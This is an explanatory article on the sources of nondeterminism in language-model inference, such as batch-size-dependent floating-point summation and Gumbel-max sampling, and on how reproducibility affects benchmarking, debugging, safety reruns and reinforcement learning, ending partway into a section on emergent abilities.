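# Why reproducible model outputs matter for evaluation, safety testing and reinforcement learning

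## Why the same prompt can give different outputs

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. A second, much simpler step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats hundreds or thousands of times to produce a full answer. The picking step usually includes a random draw, so a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. More surprisingly, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the random draw switched off.

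Outputs that change from run to run are a problem for anyone who uses them as measurements. They make it harder to check benchmark scores, safety tests and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own samples. Some researchers want to make outputs exactly identical. Others think only the frequencies of different outputs need to stay the same, and some who work on training would accept the differences and correct for them statistically. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where the variation comes from, and the usual explanation is partly wrong.

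### From a prompt to a token

At each step the model produces a list of numbers called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For logits $a_i$ and a setting $T$ called the temperature,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(a_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/T)}$$

A high temperature makes the token probabilities more equal, while a temperature near zero puts nearly all the probability on the token with the largest logit. The model's weights do not change after training, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same probabilities.

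Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, which is what "temperature zero" means in practice. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The textbook way to do this is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a random point on the line and take the token whose segment contains it. Most modern inference engines (the software that runs a trained model to produce text, such as vLLM or SGLang) use another method, the Gumbel-max trick, because it runs faster on graphics processors, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain. The engine draws a separate random number $g_i$ for each token and applies the rule

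$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + g_i)$$

To sample each noise term $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, we draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $-\log(-\log u)$. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the values of $u$ are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise terms are then −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding the logs of the probabilities gives −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24, so the second token has the highest total and is chosen, although the first was more probable.

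*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a poster session to explain why this rule picks each token with the right frequency. Students arrive at an average rate of 8 an hour and professors at 2 an hour, so the first arrival is a student with probability 8/(8+2), or 0.8. Similarly, if each token arrives at a rate equal to its probability, the first token to arrive is a correct random draw. Taking the negative logarithm of the waiting times turns the shortest wait into the largest $\log p_i + g_i$.

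A generator computes the random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Someone who records the seed can therefore recreate every $g_i$. The rule's only inputs are this noise and the probabilities, so the same values of both give the same token. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) extends this to whole texts, where the model, the prompt and the noise values together determine the exact output sequence. Karvonen and colleagues write the rule in the equivalent form $\arg\max_i (a_i + T g_i)$, which reduces to greedy decoding at $T = 0$ because the noise drops out.

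Reusing a seed does not by itself guarantee the same output on a busy server. The standard sampling function in PyTorch, the library underneath most of these systems, can give results that depend on which other requests the server is handling. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the SGLang developers replaced this function with one that computes the Gumbel noise directly from each request's seed.

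If two greedy runs of the same prompt give different outputs, or two sampled runs with the same random noise do, the model must have computed different token probabilities.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store these probabilities, and the numbers used to calculate them, in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. A machine that keeps three significant digits would compute (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because each addition gives 1004, which it rounds to 1000. It would compute 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010, because it adds the fours first to get 8, then rounds 1008 to 1010.

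Unlike exact addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an influential account of how this affects language models, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It includes a script that sums four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 shuffled orders. The total should always be zero, but the script produces 102 different totals.

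A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer. Floating-point addition is non-associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. A machine that always used the same order would make the same rounding errors and give the same answer every time. Non-associativity therefore makes outputs vary only when something changes the order.

### Concurrent threads or batch size

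The common explanation is concurrency. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, and they add their numbers in the order they finish, which varies unpredictably. Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had believed this, "like many others", in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short commentary with the same title as the work it discusses.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the idea by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. Every result was identical to the last bit, even though many threads ran in parallel. The order in which threads finish can change a sum only if the program uses an "atomic add", which lets many processor cores add to one memory location in whatever order they arrive. A typical forward pass (the computation that turns text into token probabilities) contains none. There is usually enough independent work for each core to compute a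 whole sum by itself, and when several cores must share a sum, standard libraries combine the partial results in a fixed order.

The concurrency account does not explain why an ordinary prompt can give different outputs, but it does apply in some other cases. Atomic adds are common in the backward pass of attention, which is part of training. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page also mentions a sum in LoRA (a method of adapting a model with small add-on weights) that the engine's deterministic mode computes in fixed pieces instead of with atomics.

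A server groups waiting requests into a batch and processes them together, because a GPU working on a single request sits mostly idle. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, and it affects how the kernels (small GPU programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication) divide up their sums. When the batch is large, each core can compute a complete sum. When it is small, there are too few sums to occupy every core, so the software splits each one among several cores and combines the parts. In the three-digit example, a single core adding from left to right gets 1000, but if one core holds the 1000 and another adds the two fours first, the combined result is 1010.

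Thinking Machines Lab showed the effect on a GPU by computing one row of a matrix product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results should be mathematically identical, but they differed by as much as 1,669 in one entry. The test matrices inflate the difference because they hold large numbers that mostly cancel out. Each computation reproduced its own result exactly every time the script ran.

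A server can be deterministic and still give a user different outputs for the same prompt. If it receives exactly the same collection of requests, it returns exactly the same collection of answers. But each user controls only one request, and the answer also depends on other people's requests, which the user can neither see nor repeat. This happens on servers that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs as well as on GPUs.

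Batch size can also affect outputs in ways other than splitting. *Detent* (2026), a paper on a deterministic serving system, describes several in current software. One widely used attention kernel sets both its number of splits and its block width based on the batch. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the software selects a tuned configuration based on the number of tokens in the batch. When several GPUs share a model, the method for adding up their partial results depends on how much data the batch sends between them. Karvonen and colleagues add that in some mixture-of-experts models, the choice of sub-network for one token can depend on the other requests. This would disturb the computation more than rounding does.

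### How a rounding error becomes a different text

These discrepancies are usually a few units in the last stored digit, and most of the time they don't change the output, because the most probable token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. The model assigns "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slightly different order of addition changes these to 0.499 and 0.500, so greedy decoding writes "butter" and the model continues with a different recipe.

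How often this can happen depends on how often a model is nearly undecided. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of accelerator chip, placed each test question in batches with randomly chosen other questions, and repeated every configuration 50 times. For about 90 percent of the ten leading candidates at each step, the probability moved by less than 0.01 percent across the runs, and for roughly 1 percent it moved by as much as 5 percent. The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most of those candidates had almost no probability to begin with. The variation was concentrated among candidates with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

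The softmax function accounts for that pattern. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the probability. With only two candidate tokens, the first token's probability $p$ depends on the gap between the logits, and its sensitivity to that gap is $p(1-p)$. A change of 0.01 in the gap moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.0025 but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0001. Fu and colleagues also found that the variation grew with batch size and was about the same on all four chips and for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They still describe the reordering partly in terms of thread scheduling, but they produced it by varying the batch.

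Sampling with a seed has the same weakness. The seed fixes the noise but not the probabilities, so a near-tie between two values of $\log p_i + g_i$ can flip just as a near-tie between two probabilities can. Karvonen and colleagues had a second computer check each sampled token, given the text so far and the same seed, and more than 98 percent of tokens matched. If each token matched independently with a probability of 98 percent, two runs of 100 tokens would still be identical only about 13 percent of the time. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI lets users set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

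### Batch-invariant kernels

The direct way to stop batch size from changing the order of addition is to write kernels that add in the same order at every batch size. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request receives the same output regardless of its position in the batch or which other requests are in the batch. This is a stricter requirement than determinism at one batch shape, which ordinary kernels mostly meet already. Operations that handle each number separately need no change, but normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention do, because they all add up long lists of numbers.

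Normalisation is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. The usual form, RMSNorm, rescales a list of numbers by the square root of their average square, which requires summing the squares. The batch-invariant kernel gives each list to a single core. With a larger batch, each core processes several lists in turn, but no individual sum changes. With a very small batch, some cores sit idle, whereas an ordinary kernel would split the lists to use them.

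The same principle applies to matrix multiplication, but there the order of addition can also depend on the hardware instruction. GPUs contain units called tensor cores that multiply blocks of numbers in one instruction, and instructions for different block sizes can add the numbers inside a block in different orders. A library that switches to a smaller block for a small batch can therefore change the result even if it never splits a sum. To avoid this, Thinking Machines Lab used one configuration for every batch size.

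Attention is harder to make batch-invariant. In this step the model relates the newest token to all the earlier ones, whose stored representations the engine keeps in a cache. When the model is generating text, each request has one new token and may have thousands of cached ones, so computing the sum without splitting it would leave most of the GPU idle for a long time. Ordinary kernels divide the cache evenly into as many pieces as they need to keep the cores busy. A cache of 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250, or into two pieces of 500 on a busier server, and the sums come out differently. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so a cache of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

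The engine must also treat cached and new tokens the same way. If the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones take up five blocks when handled separately (three and two), but four when handled together. Thinking Machines Lab avoids this discrepancy by writing the new tokens into the cache before attention begins.

The SGLang team had a related problem with long prompts, which its engine processes in chunks. If two users each send a 6,000-token prompt, the two don't fit in one 8,192-token chunk, and by default the engine filled the remaining space with the start of the second prompt. This split the second prompt in the middle of one of the fixed pieces, at a point that depended on the length of the first user's prompt. The fix, according to LMSYS, is to split prompts only at the boundaries between pieces and leave the rest for the next chunk.

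All this slows the kernels somewhat, since they may no longer use the fastest arrangement for each batch. *BlockLock* (2026) instead leaves the stock kernels unchanged and keeps the batch size and the shape of the compared runs constant, so the order of addition should stay the same. CoRun also runs the model with a repeatable shape.

Even with batch invariance, Thinking Machines Lab points out that a different GPU model or PyTorch version may give different numerical results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can also change the output, even under greedy decoding, and that batch-invariant kernels alone do not prevent this. A developer who promises identical outputs can therefore do so only for a specific hardware and software setup.

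### The test with 1,000 completions

Thinking Machines Lab measured the size of the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This split produced only two groups, so nearly all of the variation arose later in the texts. When the lab repeated the test with the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

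The second half of the test is better evidence for the batch-size explanation, because the variation disappeared even though the GPU was running as many threads as before. The test used only one prompt and one model, but the SGLang team found the same pattern with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They ran 50 trials for each of several tests, which varied the batch size, mixed short and long prompts, and used prompts that shared a beginning. Each test produced between 1 and 18 distinct outputs in normal mode, but only 1 in deterministic mode with each of three attention kernels.

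### Three standards of stability

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standards of reproducibility, and much of the dispute is about which one to aim for.

Bitwise determinism, the strictest form of reproducibility, means that the same request gives exactly the same numbers and tokens every time, whatever else the server is doing. Distributional reproducibility means that repeated runs give the same frequencies of outcomes, though single outputs may differ. For example, a model that solves a problem in about 70 of 100 sampled attempts today should solve it in about 70 of 100 next week, allowing for chance. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning of the output or the result of the task stay the same, however the wording changes.

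The Feynman completions fail the first standard. At the 103rd token they arguably pass the third, since Queens is part of New York City. The second is less straightforward. Under greedy decoding, the split of 992 to 8 reflects how the server happened to group requests during the test, so it isn't a probability, and a less busy server might have produced a different split or none. Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's own uncertainty, but with greedy decoding on an ordinary server it comes only from numerical noise.

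People often confuse greedy decoding, which is a rule for picking tokens, with determinism, which is a property of the whole system. The 80 texts about Feynman show that a system can decode greedily and still not be deterministic. Sampling at a higher temperature can also be deterministic if the system supports it. SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference* shows how to request five different jokes at temperature 0.8 by using the seeds 42 to 46, and repeating a request with the same seed gives the same joke. vLLM's deterministic mode, which is still in beta, does the same at temperature 0.7.

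Joshi and colleagues do not clearly separate exact repeatability from greedy decoding. Their definition of bitwise determinism requires "no sampling", and their experiments compare a single greedy answer with ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. This comparison may well show that one greedy answer is a poor summary of a model, but it cannot show that exact repeatability is harmful, because the ten samples could have been exactly repeatable too.

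## The case for making outputs identical

Horace He ends his Thinking Machines Lab article on batch size by arguing that engineers can, with a little work, find and remove the causes of small numerical differences. He rejects as "defeatism" the habit of dismissing these differences because language models already choose tokens at random. Engineers with this habit might widen the tolerance of a test that compares two numerical results until it passes, or assume there is no real bug when two systems assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

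Widening a test's tolerance is risky even when the current discrepancy comes only from rounding. Suppose ordinary changes in batch size move a token's probability by up to 0.001, and a new bug moves it by 0.0005. A test with a tolerance wide enough to allow for the batch-size changes can't catch the bug. If correct software always gives the same number, the tolerance can be zero and any difference is worth investigating.

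Most of what the deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM offer comes down to being able to change one thing at a time.

### Giving two models the same luck

Suppose a developer retrains a model and its benchmark score rises from 70 to 72 percent. The retraining may have helped, or the second run may have had luckier random draws. If the developer keeps the questions, the software and the draws the same, the difference between the two runs must come from the model.

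Nina Corvelo Benz and colleagues develop this idea in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. They imagine an evaluator comparing two models without knowing that they are copies of each other. If the copies use separate random draws, each will get some questions right that the other gets wrong, and the evaluator may need many answers to conclude that they are equally good. With shared draws, the copies give the same answers, so their scores never differ.

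Coupled generation runs all the models under comparison with the same random draws. In practice, the evaluator uses the same seed for each model, which takes no extra computation. Each model still produces every output with its usual probability, and coupling changes only how the outputs of different models are paired.

Different models can still choose different tokens when they share the same noise. In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise terms −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37 led to the second token being selected. If another model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same noise selects the second token again. If a third model gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the sums of log probability and noise are −0.29, −1.50 and −2.63, so the first token is selected. The Gumbel-max rule has a property called counterfactual stability, which means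 roughly that if it picks a token for one model, it would, with the same noise, also pick that token for a model that gives it a higher probability.

For example, suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and model A answers correctly with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.7. With separate draws, B alone is right 28 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.4) and A alone is right 18 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.3). With shared draws, B is right whenever A is, so B alone is right 10 percent of the time and A alone never is. The average gap is 10 points either way, but separate draws add lucky results on both sides that cancel out only on average. Sharing draws removes them, which reduces the variance of the difference on one question from 0.45 to 0.09.

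For a whole benchmark, take a fixed set of $n$ questions and let each model's score on a question vary with variance $s^2$ because of the random draws. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two models' scores that the shared draws create. The difference on one question then has variance $s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2$, and averaging over $n$ questions divides this by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score difference}) = \frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}$$

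This follows from the paper's more general result that separate draws add twice the covariance of the two scores to the variance of their difference.

Suppose there are 400 questions and each model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, so that $s^2$ is 0.25. With separate draws, $r$ is 0, the variance is 0.00125 and the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If shared draws raise $r$ to 0.5, the variance halves to 0.000625 and the standard error falls to 2.5 points. To get the same precision with separate draws, the evaluator would need 800 answers from each model instead of 400. The formula leaves out the noise from the choice of questions, which sharing draws does not reduce.

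Benz and colleagues measured the savings with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and three compressed versions of the largest. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they collected ten answers to each question, each with a different seed. When they compared the two smaller models on college computer science, coupled generation needed 40 percent fewer samples to bring the error down to about 3.4 points. For more similar models the saving reached 75 percent. By the formula above, these savings correspond to correlations of 0.4 and 0.75. They found similar results with Mistral and Qwen models, and on a mathematics and a programming benchmark. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and coupling made no difference.

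The method therefore helps most when a developer compares versions of the same model, where the true differences are often small. It also requires the models to share a vocabulary of tokens.

The saving may be smaller for long answers. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three checkpoints (copies saved during its reinforcement learning). The models wrote answers of up to 768 tokens to 128 prompts, and another language model graded them from 1 to 10. The standard error with shared draws was 0.83 to 0.88 times that with separate draws, so shared draws needed roughly 23 to 32 percent fewer samples for the same precision. The gain was probably modest because once two answers differ by a token, the same noise acts on different texts and no longer keeps them similar. A second method reuses the original model's entire answer for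 a checkpoint whenever the checkpoint's probabilities allow it. Its ratios were lower, at 0.72 to 0.77.

Coupling requires shared noise but not bitwise determinism, and an ordinary server can supply that noise if its engine respects the seed. Rounding will still flip an occasional near-tie and lower $r$ somewhat. Two identical copies of a model would then no longer match on every question, so an evaluator who saw a small difference would need more samples to tell whether it was real. The savings are a good reason to record seeds, but a weaker one to use batch-invariant kernels.

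### When shared draws change a ranking

Many leaderboards show a judge two models' answers to the same prompt and count how often each model wins. The choice between shared and separate draws can change these win rates, even with unlimited data. In the example with models A and B, A wins 18 percent of comparisons with separate draws and none with shared draws.

With only two models, B comes out ahead either way, but with three the order can change. Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with one preferred answer and one worse answer. The first three columns of numbers below show each model's probability of giving the preferred answer, and the last two show its average win rate against the other models.

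| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.155 (third) | 0.053 (first) |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.157 (second) | 0.023 (third) |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.162 (first) | 0.030 (second) |

With shared draws, Model 1 moves from last place to first. On prompt 1, all three models give the preferred answer about half the time, so with separate draws each often wins just because its opponent happened to give the worse answer. Model 3 has the most of these lucky wins. Shared draws remove them, and the ranking then matches the models' average probabilities of giving the preferred answer.

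The paper concludes that a model's apparent advantage on a leaderboard may come from the randomness of generation. This is true in the example, but only because the example counts wins and ignores losses. If the leaderboard subtracts each model's losses from its wins, the models rank in the same order with shared and separate draws, because every lucky win for one model is also a loss for another. The scoring rule is therefore at least partly responsible. Zhang and colleagues say, more neutrally, that what a pairwise judge measures can depend on how the evaluator couples the draws.

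The effect was small when Benz and colleagues tested it on real models. They took 500 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, generated answers with ten seeds and had GPT-4o judge each pair. With separate draws, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6 and 38.3 percent. With shared draws, the rates were 36.7 and 35.6 percent, and the original model ranked first alone. The other four models kept their places.

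### Rerunning a failure

Suppose a user reports a wrong answer, and the developer sends the same prompt and gets a right one. On an ordinary server, the developer can conclude very little from this. Someone may have fixed the fault, or it may appear only occasionally, or only when the server is busy. If a fault affects one attempt in 20, a developer who has fixed nothing still has a 36 percent chance of getting 20 correct answers in a row. That chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until the developer tries 59 times.

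On a deterministic system, the recorded request fails every time until something changes, so the developer can change one component at a time and see which change stops the failure.

The same property allows very strict regression tests, which check that new software has not broken anything that used to work. A team can store the outputs for a set of prompts and confirm after each update that every token is the same. This works best for updates that should not affect the outputs, such as a new way of distributing requests among servers. An update that changes the arithmetic will flip some near-ties, so some outputs will differ from the stored ones even if the update does no harm. A patch can also flip a near-tie and make a recorded failure disappear without fixing the underlying fault, so the developer still needs repeated samples to measure how often the fault occurs.

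Exact reruns also help people outside the company. A tester who finds a harmful answer could hand over the request, the seed and the software versions, and the developer or a regulator could produce the same answer. Without exact reruns, a rare harmful answer usually won't come up again, and the developer can truthfully say that it didn't.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models give worse answers to some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company took weeks to find them because the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

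The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. Starting on August 5, it affected about 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. The second bug occasionally assigned high probabilities to tokens that should have been unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word.

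The third bug is the most relevant to determinism. It came from the compiler for Google's TPU chips and affected the step that finds the most probable tokens. This step sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the faulty code from both as a precaution.

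This bug's history fits He's warning. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and its engineers added a workaround. They later found the cause, which was that some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so the most probable token could differ between them. In August 2025, the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which turned out to have been hiding the compiler bug as well.

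Batch-invariant software would probably have made the third bug easier to catch. On an ordinary server, engineers expect outputs to depend a little on the batch, so a changed answer does not alarm them. If the software is supposed to be batch-invariant, getting different answers to the same request alone and in a batch proves there is a fault.

It is less clear that determinism would have helped with the rest. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, whose outputs are unlikely to match bit for bit. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong, so in many cases they would have had no request to rerun. Anthropic put much of the blame on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on its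 live systems and better debugging tools. It did not promise deterministic inference, although it did replace the approximate method for finding the top tokens with an exact one and accept a small loss of efficiency.

### A sampler that disagrees with itself

The remaining argument from He concerns reinforcement learning. One system, the sampler, generates answers. A separate system, the trainer, computes the probability of each token in those answers and adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. Training is on-policy when the samples come from the same policy (the model with its current weights) that the trainer is updating. But the sampler and the trainer usually run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens even when their weights are identical. This training-inference mismatch unintentionally makes the training off-policy.

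Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.500 in one batch and 0.499 in another. The trainer cannot match both numbers, so a team that wants the sampler and trainer to match exactly must first make the sampler give the token the same probability in every batch.

This argument is sound, but it establishes only a necessary condition for exact agreement between the sampler and the trainer. A sampler can repeat its own results exactly and still add numbers in a different order from the trainer. Thinking Machines Lab also had to modify its training software, and then measured a gap of exactly zero between the two throughout a training run. The argument also doesn't show whether training needs exact agreement, which has to be tested by experiment.

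### What an exact rerun requires

Batch invariance stops other people's requests from affecting the result. Anyone who wants an exact rerun must also record and restore everything else that affects the result.

| What must stay the same | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|
| Weights and number format | Retraining or compressing the model changes the token probabilities. |
| Tokenizer | The same text may split into different tokens, so the model gets a different input. |
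| Prompt template | The model sees different instructions or markers around the user's message. |
| Seed and decoding settings | The engine makes different random draws or applies a different rule to them. |
| Engine version and settings | New kernels may add numbers in a different order. |
| GPU model and software libraries | The same operation may round differently. |
| Number of GPUs | The partial sums combine differently. |
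| Tools | A search engine or database may return something new. |
| Environment | An agent may find different files, installed packages or times on the clock. |

The first seven rows describe a model that only writes text, and a careful team can save all of them in a configuration file and an archive. The last two rows matter for agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. The items in these two rows are harder to control because they often belong to someone else. If a web search returns one new result, the agent's next prompt changes, and its output can change too, even if the engine is deterministic.

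A tester can get around this by storing every tool's reply and playing it back during the rerun. That works as long as the agent makes the same calls in the same order. When the tester compares two models, the second may soon make a call that the first never made, which will have no stored reply.

### What hosted services promise

People who use a model through a company's API, which lets their programs send it requests, control only a few of these conditions. They can repeat the prompt and the settings, but the company chooses the hardware and the engine and decides how to batch the requests. Companies therefore limit what they promise about reproducibility.

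OpenAI makes only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed, according to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces. By October 2026 the page listed the seed setting as deprecated, which usually means a company discourages its use and may remove it. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects, but a user on the company's developer forum reported in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that they could find no way to set a seed in Responses.

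OpenAI's system fingerprint is a code that identifies the backend configuration behind an answer. According to OpenAI, it changes when the customer alters the request settings or when the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes the results as "(mostly) deterministic", and the output still has a small chance of differing when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match.

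A fingerprint can show customers that the backend has changed, but it doesn't let them go back to the old one. Eventually they lose access to the model as well. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and after that nobody outside the company will be able to rerun a test on it.

Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, has been more open about the limits. In a 2024 version of *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, it warned that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint matched. It also warned that longer outputs were generally less repeatable, and it kept this second warning in a version from December 2025. Longer outputs contain more near-ties between possible next tokens, so rounding errors have more chances to change which token is chosen.

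Other companies make similar promises. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes identical outputs from a fixed seed as a best effort, with no guarantee. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for its Ruby library, warns that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. Cohere makes the strongest promise, that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. That may be enough for an afternoon of debugging, but not for a researcher checking a published result a year later.

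For now, an outsider who needs an exact rerun has to use an open-weight model on hardware they control, or get the provider to do it for them.

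## The case for stable distributions instead of identical outputs

Reproducing a model's output exactly doesn't show how often the model would produce it. In *Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026), Joshi and colleagues argue that for most purposes this frequency matters more than what the model did in a single run. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so in their view treating one answer to each prompt as the official one misrepresents the model. They want developers to keep the frequencies of different outcomes stable and let individual answers vary.

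Proponents of stable distributions accept exact repeatability for regression tests, for audits that have to replay past behaviour and for some kinds of reinforcement learning. They object to making it the normal way to run and test models.

### One question and twenty samples

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40 percent of samples. Greedy decoding on a deterministic server gives the same answer every time, so the model scores either 0 or 1 on this question, and repeating the test does not reveal the 40 percent success rate.

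An evaluator who draws 20 samples instead can expect about 8 correct answers. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/20}$, or 11 percentage points, and the count falls between 4 and 12 about 96 percent of the time. This gives only a rough estimate of the 40 percent, but with 96 samples the standard error falls to 5 points.

Rare successes take far more samples to find. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with $n$ samples per problem, a pass rate below $1/n$ will probably look like zero. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 samples will contain no correct answer. The researchers therefore drew at least 16,384 samples per problem from each model, which came to about 500 million samples for GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems.

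A pass rate also depends on the decoding settings. Joshi and colleagues mostly sample at temperature 0.7, which would turn token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. They also use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold (here 90 percent) and drops the rest. The same model would have a different pass rate at temperature 1, so "the model's distribution" is ambiguous without the settings.

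Stable frequencies are also harder to check than identical text. One changed character is enough to show that two outputs differ, but an evaluator needs about 350 samples from before a change and 350 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a pass rate has fallen from 40 to 30 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Pooling many questions reduces the number of samples needed for each one, but a rise on one question can then offset a fall on another.

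### Reworded questions and detailed instructions

The paper's first capability experiment starts from the history of GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Models matched the estimated human score within about two years, but researchers then found that many relied on shortcuts and failed when the wording changed. Joshi and colleagues think that scoring one fixed answer per prompt risks overestimating models in the same way.

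The researchers took four GLUE tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and reworded the questions in three ways: paraphrases, small changes of vocabulary or grammar, and rewrites meant to confuse a model without changing the right answer. Seventeen models, including GPT-4o and Claude, answered each question once with greedy decoding, then ten times at temperature 0.7, with the most common answer counted. For each method, the researchers divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 means rewording did not lower accuracy.

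GPT-4o's ratio was 0.75–0.84 with greedy decoding, depending on the task, and 0.87–0.93 with voting. Claude's rose from 0.79–0.82 to 0.85–0.91. Most of the other models also had higher ratios with voting, although greedy decoding did better for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B when they judged whether a sentence was positive or negative.

These gaps are surprisingly large. The prompts asked for an answer in a fixed format, such as A, B or C. If a model replies with the letter alone, greedy decoding and a vote over many samples will both pick the most probable letter. Voting can do much better only if the model writes something before the letter or expresses the same answer in several ways. The ratio is also hard to interpret, because it rises if accuracy on the original questions falls, and the paper's charts show only the ratios.

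A related test used InstruSum, a benchmark that pairs news articles with instructions about the length, content and style of a summary. The researchers compared one greedy summary with the best of eight sampled ones. The share of summaries that met all the requirements rose from 48 to 64 percent for LLaMA-3 and from 49 to 68 percent for Mixtral-8×22B, but only from 30 to 35 percent for the much smaller Phi-2.

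The same checks were used to choose the best of eight summaries and to judge whether it succeeded, so choosing was almost certain to improve the results. This finding is useful to someone who can run such checks automatically, but it doesn't show that a sampled summary is better than a greedy one. The setup included a single sampled summary per article, which would have separated the effect of sampling from the effect of choosing, but the results table omits it. The largest gains are also given as 10 to 13 points in the text, but work out to 16 and 19 from the table.

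### Abilities that appear with scale

Researchers call an ability "emergent" when small models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. Joshi and colleagues claim that these jumps are clear when models sample several answers but effectively vanish under greedy decoding.

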